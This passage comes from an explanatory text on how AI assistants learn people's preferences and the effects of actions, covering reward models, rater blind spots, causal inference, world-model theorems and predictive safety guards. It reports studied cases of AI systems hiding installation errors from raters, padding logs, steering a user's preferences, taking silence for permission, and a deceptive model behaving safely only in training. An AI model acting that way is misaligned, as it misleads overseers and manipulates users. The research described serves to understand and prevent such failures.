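P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A's score is 1 higher, and 88 per cent if it is 2 higher. In training, the network scores both answers, the formula turns the scores into a probability, and the loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the answer the rater chose. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

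This is the same kind of noise that made the slightly random person in the building informative. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof by Skalse and colleagues about a rater who follows the formula and sees everything the AI does. Unlimited comparisons from her determine how good each possible course of action is for her, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice, which is enough to find the best policy. Comparisons can also cover things a rater would never choose for herself. For example, the viewer who watches only thrillers can say whether she would rather see a comedy or a western.

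A comparison is still behaviour, and the formula makes the normative assumption that what a rater chooses more often is better for her. The proof also assumes that all the choices come from a single set of wants.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose that 100 people compare two answers, A and B, and that B is worth 0 to all of them. Sixty gain 1 from A and the other 40 lose 5. The average value of A is

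(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4,

so B is better on average. But if each person picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and a language model trained on those scores learns to give answer A.

Asking a million people from the same population would only measure the 60 per cent more precisely. If the other 40 per cent lost 500 each instead of 5, they would still vote the same way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but isn't shown to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is the group a rater belongs to. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover even the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone, however many there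 are. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthier families. Most users don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

They also show that a fitted reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison against the others. Under this well-known voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. The ranking matches the order of average values if the hidden differences between raters are equally large and equally random for every option. Ordinary disagreement is therefore fairly harmless, and the serious errors come from options that matter enormously to a minority.

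Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on a public set of comparisons in which half the raters had judged which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, without telling the model which question each rater had answered. On prompts designed to get harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was almost as good at judging helpfulness. The range shows that raters disagree about an answer, but not how much weight each group should get. Averaging isn't obviously right either, because it lets the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

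### Raters who miss things

Raters often see only part of what an AI did. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs software and the rater sees only a log. The AI can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, she prefers it to one with an error, and training on her ratings teaches the AI to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater is too suspicious when she sees no message, the AI learns to fill the log with details she doesn't want to read, to show that it did the work.

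*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating a rating as a judgement of what the rater believes happened, instead of what really happened. In a version of its computer code example with invented scores, a rater gives working code 4 points and takes off 10 for a security hole. Two working programs each have a hole, but she notices the hole in only one, so she gives that program −6 and the other 4. Her ratings of other programs have already shown that working code is worth 4 points to her.

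A learner that assumes she saw both holes has to fit two very different ratings of equivalent programs. Its best fit is the average, −5 per hole, which is half the true penalty. A learner that accounts for what she missed uses only the first rating and gets −10. If she had missed both holes, the first learner would have concluded that holes don't matter, while the second would have treated her ratings as no evidence about them.

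The repair depends on knowing what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried it with simulated raters, whose beliefs they knew exactly, in four cases where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three, though one of these successes was luck because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. They also prove that slightly wrong assumptions about a rater's beliefs do little damage, as long as the correct beliefs would have left no ambiguity. With real raters, someone has to specify the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest modeling them from the internal features of a large language model, but haven't tested this.

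A rater can also have all the information in front of her and not take it in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. In his model, the log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

default + attention × true difference.

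The default covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. With no default, A wins 60 per cent of the time if the true difference is 0.4 and attention is 1, or if the true difference is 4 and attention is 0.1. A also wins 60 per cent of the time if attention is zero and raters have a default of 0.4 in its favour. We can't distinguish these cases from votes alone, even with more votes or a larger reward model.

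Uneven attention can put the scores in the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A's advantages are subtle, so raters choose it over B only 52.5 per cent of the time, and over C equally often. B's advantage over C is obvious, so they choose B over C 62 per cent of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because it beats C by such a wide margin.

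If single scores explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. In this example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Xing looked for loops that don't add up to zero in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The part that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2 per cent of the pattern, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it may come from pooling different people and questions rather than from inattention.

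Recording how long raters take might help. In an experiment where people judged the angles of bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their speed gave some information about the size of the difference that their choices didn't. But raters have no reason to slow down for a flaw they never notice.

### Instructions and shared assumptions

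Instructions can give an assistant information that it couldn't get by watching what people do. For example, an owner who says "Keep anything about the dispute" is describing an exception that her past deletions couldn't have revealed. The assistant still has to work out which files are about the dispute, and whether she will want them after the case is over. People also can't always say in advance what they will like. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. When the two differ, an assistant can't assume that either one is what the person really wants.

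The best reply to the problem of planners and rewards is that people have already solved most of it for each other and written down the results. Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell wants from mistakes, presents this idea in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People usually agree about when somebody is angry, and that being drunk makes decisions worse, because they share assumptions about what humans are like. Armstrong therefore calls the problem impossible in theory but doable in practice. If developers can extract these shared assumptions, they don't have to derive them from first principles.

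Commenters objected that learning the assumptions people use to interpret each other is no easier than learning their values directly. Those assumptions must also be inferred from behaviour and brains, so the same theorem applies to them. Copying them would also copy people's mistakes about each other. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions was no easier, but thought it could be done, and pointed out that a system that has them can use them to interpret anybody.

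Language models make the reply much stronger, because the novels, advice columns and court judgments they learn from often contain explicit statements of what someone wanted and what they did by mistake. This greatly reduces the theorem's practical importance but doesn't refute it, since the theorem is about behaviour without any interpretation. Judging a particular case is still difficult, as it is for people, because text about people in general doesn't explain why this owner keeps putting off her tax return.

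### Centaur

Another approach is to train a language model on records of what people chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They tested it on the 10 per cent of participants they had held out, and on some experiments that weren't in the training data.

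Each score in the table is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. Lower scores are better. The scores in the first row correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
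| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used the task descriptions, using the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced them with an order always to answer J. When they left only the sequence of keys the person had pressed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and doesn't truly understand instructions.

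The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text still showed a participant who often pressed other keys. A sensible human reader would also have predicted that this person would keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that the critique doesn't refute the wider programme but does shift the burden of proof.

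The test with only key presses is more relevant here because it shows that a model can predict choices well without identifying people's preferences. A sequence such as "J, J, I, J" doesn't show what either key does, so the model can't infer from it what the person wants. On two tasks, the model still predicted choices better than models psychologists had built for the purpose.

Other critics deny that Centaur explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and so can only become a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching human choices is a sign that the model works as a mind does. Critics in a news story by O'Grady (2025) point out that Centaur can recall more digits and react faster than people can.

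Even a perfect Centaur wouldn't be enough to infer people's preferences. It would give the probability of everything a person might do, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the observer already had. A prediction that a gambler will try to win back his losses doesn't show that he wants to be the sort of person who does that. A language model may well have learned that gamblers often regret it, but from what people have written about gambling, not from the 10 million choices.

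### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Some older arguments about the dangers of AI were about how hard it is to specify what people want. In a 2007 example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine gets her out by blowing the building up. Ruling out every outcome of this kind in advance seemed to require writing down most of human morality. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made it much easier to specify what people want than Yudkowsky and others had expected. GPT-4 could judge ordinary outcomes about as sensibly as a person could, and it gave its judgement when asked, so developers could use it to evaluate another system's plans.

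Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. A con artist, for example, may understand what his victims want without acting in their interest.

I think Barnett is right that specification has become much easier. A developer no longer has to list everything that can go wrong in a burning building. But this is evidence about what models know, and the reply is about what they do. We can test a model's knowledge by asking whether the owner would mind losing her contracts, but to find out whether it acts on that knowledge, we have to give it a job in which deleting them would be convenient.

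A model may be able to explain what people want and still fail to act on it. GPT-5.6 sometimes took silence for permission, though it could presumably have explained why silence isn't permission. Knowing what people value also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a dangerous model that behaves safely only during training also needs to know what people consider safe. Using one model's judgement to control another is limited too, because a system that searches for highly rated plans may find unusual ones that the judge gets wrong.

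### Whether preferences are the right target

Rodemann and colleagues argue against fitting AI to observed human behaviour before its release, which challenges the assumption so far that an AI should learn people's preferences if it can. Many of the errors in such data don't shrink as the sample grows. The people who agree to rate answers differ from those who don't, and some raters tend to pick whichever option comes first. Raters also change, since someone who has read a thousand chatbot answers may come to like that style, so the training affects the preferences it is supposed to measure. People also break rules that they accept. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should prefer *x* to *z*, but in experiments people often choose otherwise, and an AI that imitates them will do the same.

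Rodemann and colleagues recommend training AI on explicit principles instead, and support this by comparing two ways of choosing words from the same language model. The first method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the second scored higher on two stated criteria, coherence and variety. Human judges also preferred the second method, choosing it 66 per cent of the time when they judged coherence. This is a good argument against imitating human text. But it relies on human ratings to decide which method was better, so it can hardly show that developers should do without such ratings. Developers also have to get their principles from somewhere, and Rodemann and colleagues defend theirs partly by saying that they have broad social agreement, which is itself a claim about people.

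Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences aren't the foundation of what people value, because people construct them from reasons and values when they need to choose. The owner may have no preference about the old drafts until somebody asks, and then form one by considering her duty to the client, the cost of storage and her dislike of clutter. She may also be unable to rank two options even though she doesn't think they are equally good. A single reward number can't represent this, because if the options had equal scores, any small bonus added to one would rank it higher, yet she might still be unable to choose.

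They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should do what a good assistant would do. This makes some difficult inferences unnecessary. If the agreed standard is to ask before destroying anything irreplaceable, the assistant doesn't need to infer how much the owner values each contract. But a good assistant also does many small things without asking, and to do them well it still has to infer what the owner would want.

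## Predicting what an action will do

Besides knowing what the owner wants, an assistant needs to know how likely each outcome is if it takes an action. Past records usually show instead how often each outcome followed when somebody took that action. The two can differ greatly because people's reasons for acting when they do are often connected with what happens next.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

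The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define exactly in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. An *observation* question is about P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* in cases where *x* happens to hold. An *intervention* question is about P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone sets *x* from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred if *x* had been different.

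All three have definite answers once we have a *structural causal model*, which consists of a causal model's equations and the probabilities of its hidden factors. To intervene on *x*, we replace the equation for *x* with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

Suppose someone rolls two dice and writes down their sum and their difference. If we see that the sum is 2, we can be certain the difference is 0, because both dice must show 1. But if the person writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 only one time in six, because writing a 2 doesn't affect the dice.

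### Refunds and angry customers

In a more realistic example, an online shop wants its assistant to decide when to offer refunds, and lets it learn from the staff's logs of 200 complaints. The invented figures below show how many customers stayed with the shop afterwards.

| | Got a refund | Got no refund |
|---|---|---|
| Angry customers | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Calm customers | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
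| All customers | 59 of 100 (59%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Both angry and calm customers were more likely to stay if they got a refund. Refunds seem to drive customers away in the bottom row, but that is because staff gave most refunds to angry customers, who were likely to leave anyway.

To estimate the effect of refunding everyone, we take the rate for each mood and weight it by how common the mood is:

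P(stay | do(refund)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%.

The same calculation for refunding nobody gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%. So refunds raise the share of customers who stay by 12.5 points, even though in the logs that share is 19 points lower among customers who got refunds.

This calculation assumes, without evidence from the logs, that among customers in the same mood, the staff's choice of whom to refund was unrelated to who was going to stay. If staff favoured angry customers who had been with the shop for years, most of whom would have stayed anyway, the refunds may have made no difference to whether angry customers stayed.

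If nobody recorded the customers' moods, the assistant has only the bottom row, which also fits a shop where staff toss a coin to decide who gets a refund and customers take a refund as an admission that the goods are bad. In that shop, refunding everyone would keep 59 per cent of customers and refunding nobody would keep 78 per cent. A million more records of the same kind would fit both shops equally well. As in the example of the two medical treatments, the records do limit the answer. Refunding everyone would keep between 29.5 and 79.5 per cent of customers, but that range is too wide to be much use.

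The error can also make a harmful action look good. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. Doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. These people do well on it, but it is deadly for everyone else.

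The shop could settle the question about refunds by tossing a coin for each customer, so that mood had no influence on who got one. Even this would not answer every counterfactual question. Suppose the trial confirms that 30 per cent of angry customers stay without a refund and 50 per cent stay with one. We still would not know whether a particular angry customer who got no refund and left would have stayed if she had got one. If refunds never drive anyone away, then out of every 100 angry customers they keep 20 of the 70 who would otherwise leave, so the chance is 20/70, or about 29 per cent. But if a refund would insult and drive away all 30 who stay without one, the 50 who stay with a refund must all come from the other 70, and the chance is 50/70, or about 71 per cent. The trial results are consistent with both figures, because nobody can both give a customer a refund and withhold it.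 According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, computing an answer requires a structural model or knowledge of some of its properties.

### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the shop's difficulty is the normal case. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that for almost every structural causal model, there is another model that produces exactly the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. There is also almost always a model that matches the original on all observations and interventions but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost" here means that if we drew a model's probabilities at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a related result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a different way to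 measure how small the set of exceptions is.

The theorem therefore implies that no amount of observation alone is enough to learn all the effects of actions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this idea is "no causes in, no causes out". More computing power doesn't help either. Nor does a general preference for simple rules, because both accounts of the shop are simple.

It does not rule out learning effects from observations together with causal assumptions, as in the calculation with moods. Most of the field works this way. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in their overview *Causal Inference* that causal inference always needs assumptions beyond those for finding associations. For example, it may be enough to know which variables influence which, without knowing by how much.

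The theorem also leaves open the possibility that language models can predict what their actions will do. Their training text includes reports of experiments, repair manuals and complaints from people whose accounts stopped working after they deleted a file. If the writers were right, these texts contain information about interventions. An agent that learns by trial and error gets such information first-hand, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning in the interventional layer. The theorem applies more directly to the details of a particular workplace. For example, a model may have read a lot about refunds without learning why the staff of one shop give them.

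### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model trained to imitate people can make another mistake when it starts acting on its own. Ortega and colleagues (2021) describe this mistake in *Shaking the foundations*. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents their example, a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

Suppose a model learns the game from recordings of players who knew where the prize was and always opened the box that contained it. The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is. It opens box 1, as half of the recorded players did, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the recorded players who opened box 1 always found it there. The real chance is one half. Opening box 1 was good evidence that the prize was there only because the recorded players knew its location, so the model's own choice is not evidence.

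The same mistake could do damage on the shared drive. Suppose 60 per cent of old folders have a backup, and the staff delete an old folder only after finding its backup, so every deletion in their logs was harmless. A model that imitates them might delete a folder without looking for a backup, then treat its own deletion as evidence that one exists. It would estimate the risk of losing the contents at zero, when the risk for an old folder picked at random is 40 per cent.

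Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. *Causal Machine Learning* identifies these delusions as the source of the common view that models of this kind "do not understand the cause and effect of their actions". The remedy is for the model to treat each action it has chosen as an intervention, so that it learns about the situation from what the action leads to but not from the fact that it acted. One way to train a model to do this is to have a teacher show what they would have done at each point in the model's own attempts, while the model learns to predict observations from what really happened.

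The problem disappears if the model can see everything that influenced the people it imitates. If the logs included the search for a backup, a model could learn that deletion is safe once a backup has been found. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical tasks are largely free of hidden influences. Learning from the results of its own actions also protects an agent. For example, a model that opens boxes at random will soon find some that contain frogs.

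### Why capable agents must have learned how the world works

Researchers at Google DeepMind have approached the problem from the other end. Instead of asking what an agent can learn from its data, they ask what it must have learned if it does well. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes a single decision, and they assume the following:

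- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine how good it is, just as a diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has.
- The best decision depends on how probable the various states of the world are.
- The agent does well after any of a very large set of changes to the world. Each change forces or shifts the value of some variables, possibly only with a certain probability, and someone tells the agent which change it is.

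They prove that, for almost all such decisions, the agent's choices are enough to recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect how good the decision is, and the probabilities of those variables. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model is approximately right. When this shortfall, called regret, is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

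An invented example shows the idea of the proof. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. We want to find *p*, the chance of rain when the wind blows from the west, just by watching a perfect decision-maker. We tell it that with probability *q* we will make the wind blow from the west and let the weather follow, and that otherwise we will force the day to be dry. Carrying the umbrella is then worth

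*q* × (3*p* − (1 − *p*)) − (1 − *q*) = 4*pq* − 1,

so the agent should take it when *q* is above 1/(4*p*). If we raise *q* gradually and the agent switches at 0.5, then *p* is 0.5. Suppose we repeat this with an east wind and it switches at 0.625. The chance of rain is then 0.4. Forcing the wind to change direction changes the chance of rain, so wind must influence rain, and we have discovered this purely from decisions about an umbrella.

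This first theorem doesn't cover most of what an office assistant does, because the assistant's actions change the situation in which it acts next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act repeatedly and pursue multi-step goals. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of actions don't change over time. A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action.

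The proof gives the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. We ask the agent to push the door 100 times and make it open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first action must show which goal it has chosen. A good agent chooses whichever is more probable. If it chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, the door must open about 70 per cent of the time. We could reconstruct the whole world model by asking such questions about every action in every state.

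They also prove how accurate the result must be. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If an outcome has true probability P, then the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an outcome has a probability of 50 per cent, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 201 steps lets us estimate that probability to within 5 percentage points. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one gives the same accuracy if it can handle goals of 401 steps.

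The guarantee is much less reassuring for rare disasters. If the true chance of hitting live files is 1 in 100, an estimate based on the same perfect agent can be off by up to about 1 percentage point, so it could be as low as zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goals need not learn about improbable outcomes. But in the earlier example of deleting a folder, that 1 per cent chance made deletion a bad choice.

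Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are a complete exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful limits on the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can see only in part. The extended theorem also requires the agent to handle far fewer goals than the original does. If the agent chooses partly at random, its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing about the door.

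These theorems show that if an agent does well across all these goals or changes, its policy contains a model of its world. This is a good reason to reject the idea that an agent could handle every new situation using only superficial associations. But to use the theorems to show that the assistant on the shared drive has such a model, we would first have to establish that it does well in situations where nobody has tested it, which is the inference we were trying to justify.

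They don't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem either. Richens and Everitt say that if an agent's training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't generalise. A shop assistant trained only on the bottom row of the refund table must therefore fail in at least one of the two shops that fit that row. Richens and colleagues prove only that an agent's policy contains a world model, in the sense that someone could extract it by asking enough questions. This doesn't imply that the agent uses the model to plan.

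### How well language models predict the effects of actions

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what happens when several people act at once. One test used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. The models received the board and one player's orders and had to predict the next board. In an easier version, they also received the other six players' orders. The table gives the percentage of boards that each method predicted without any mistakes.

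| | All players' orders given | One player's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, with no extra training | 40.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Assuming that every given order succeeds | 51.1 | 7.7 |

The trained model had learned a lot about how the game works, but was much worse at anticipating the other players. In the phases where armies move and fight, it predicted 1.8 per cent of boards correctly when it saw only one player's orders. A baseline that assumed these orders succeeded and nobody else did anything got 1.9 per cent right. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

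These scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Players choose their orders in secret, so even the best possible forecaster would often get some detail of the board wrong, and nobody knows how high it would score. The gap was much smaller on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The trained Qwen3-8B correctly predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour 65.5 per cent of the time when it was given every trader's orders, and 60.2 per cent when it was given only one trader's.

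For an agent deciding what to do, it matters more whether a model can predict the results of actions that nobody took. Game records don't contain these results, but the rules of Diplomacy determine them. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders and used a program that applies the rules to work out what would have happened. In some cases, the new orders led to the same board as the old ones. The trained Qwen3-8B predicted a difference in 59.6 per cent of these cases when given only that player's orders, and in 29.4 per cent when given everyone's. Ni and colleagues explain that a model which has to predict the other players' orders may predict different ones each time, and then attribute the difference to the action. GPT-6-Sol did worse when given everyone's orders, wrongly predicting a difference in 83.3 per cent of cases instead of 40.4 per cent.

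Such errors can mislead an agent that relies on the predictions. Ni and colleagues had an agent propose up to ten sets of orders, predict the result of each and choose the best. When the model wasn't given the other players' orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of options, but the real gain hardly changed. An agent that picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. When the model was given the other players' orders, more options did increase the real gain, and the best model did nearly as well as the program that applies the rules.

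Imperfect predictions can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained one player on 1,000 real games and another on 1,000 games simulated by a model. The first avoided losing in 47.5 per cent of test games, and the second in 43 per cent. A player trained on both sets avoided losing in 53.5 per cent, almost matching the 54 per cent for one trained on 2,000 real games.

### Predictions as a safety check

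Some developers have an agent predict the consequences of each action before it acts, so that it can avoid causing harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on computer office work and simulated household chores. It compared agents that got no predictions, agents that could ask for predictions but were free to ignore them, and agents with a guard that blocked actions it predicted would be harmful.

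The guard made all four models safer on the office tasks. Qwen3.5-27B's score for staying within its permissions rose from 76.8 out of 100 without predictions to 85.1 with the guard, and GPT-5.6-Terra's rose from 72.5 to 78.3. But three of the four models completed less of their work, and the guard used about six times as much computation. Optional advice made two of the models slightly less safe than no advice. On the household chores, the guard clearly increased the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash finished safely, from 20 to 33 per cent, but reduced it for the other three models.

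The predictions were often poor at finding dangers, even when their overall accuracy was high. For example, if 5 of every 100 actions are harmful, a predictor that calls every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions further ahead generally missed more risks. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that deletes files, because the damage may not appear until somebody opens the accounts at the end of the month.

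Better predictions might not be enough to make an agent safe. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the guard's predictions with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, though the model completed less work. They also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system to see its actual effects. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because harm could still come from later steps. At least part of a guard's benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent and making it reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

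An agent may also correctly predict what an action will do and take it anyway. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They used a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The model's internal activity also often contained better information about its situation than its moves reflected. Reasoning before each move reduced this gap but didn't remove it. These results come from one model in a toy world, but they illustrate how an agent can have a world model and fail to use it.

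### Forecasting contests

AI systems have become very good at predicting events that they don't influence. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the contest before. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025.

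These results show that AI can predict what large numbers of people will do, at least over weeks and months and when the question is clear. They are good evidence that human behaviour is not too unpredictable for such systems, and they suggest that the poor results in Diplomacy may not last.

However, a good forecast of what will happen isn't always a good guide to what to do. Suppose a forecaster learns that the shop's staff have given a customer a refund, but knows nothing about the customer's mood. The correct forecast is a 59 per cent chance that the customer will stay, because the refund is a sign that the customer was angry. An assistant deciding whether to refund a randomly chosen customer needs to know how likely that customer is to stay if refunded, which is 72.5 per cent. A contest that scores only forecasts of what happens wouldn't test whether a system can work out this second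 figure. A system that forecasts so accurately may well be good at both, but finding out requires an experiment or a task in which the system acts.

### Actions that change what people want

Some actions change the preferences that an assistant is trying to serve. A woman who enjoys writing to her clients may let an assistant draft a few letters when she is busy, and a year later find writing them herself a chore. Most methods for learning preferences assume that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that this assumption can lead developers to reward an AI for influencing people in ways those people may not want.

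The table shows how this can happen, using invented scores for how good each arrangement is for her.

| | By her present wants | By the wants she would have after a year of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| She writes her own letters | 5 | 3 |
| The assistant writes them | 2 | 8 |

A user now prefers to write her own letters, but after a year of using the assistant's drafts she would prefer not to. If the assistant judges each future by the preferences she would have in it, leaving her preference alone scores 5 and changing it scores 8, so the assistant has a reason to change it. Her ratings afterwards would be high and sincere.

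Judging everything by her present wants would prevent this, but it would also give the assistant a reason to talk her out of anything she would have to learn to like, such as a new language or a different kind of work. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change, and each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. They find that limiting how far ahead the AI plans can help somewhat, since an AI that plans only a short way ahead gains less from changing people slowly.

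To avoid such influence, an assistant has to predict how its actions will change her wants, and the logs are misleading here, as they were with the refunds. If the people who use drafts most also like them most, the drafts may have changed their tastes, or people who already disliked writing may have used them more. A trial that offered drafts to users at random could measure the average effect, but not the counterfactual of what this particular woman would have wanted if the assistant had left her alone. Even a correct prediction of that wouldn't settle whether her old wants or her new ones should count, which depends on a normative assumption.

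## Applying what was learned to new situations

A change in what somebody wants is only one way the world can come to differ from a model's training data. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues that novel situations are the riskiest for an AI that maximises reward, because there it may plan with the wrong model of the world or pursue a reward signal that no longer matches what people intended.

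### What can change

Call what the model receives *x* and the right answer *y*. The frequency of each combination is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*),

and either factor can change.

A change in P(*x*) is a change in the inputs. Suppose the firm's assistant learned to recognise invoices from typed pages and now receives photographs of handwritten ones. What counts as an invoice has not changed, so a rule that captured it would still work. The assistant fails only if it learned a different rule that happened to give the same answers on typed pages, such as looking for a printed table.

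A change in P(*y* | *x*) is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. If a new tax law makes firms keep invoices for ten years instead of six, the right answer for an eight-year-old invoice changes from "delete" to "keep", although the invoice looks the same. The old examples are now misleading, and learning from them more thoroughly doesn't help, so somebody has to tell the assistant about the law.

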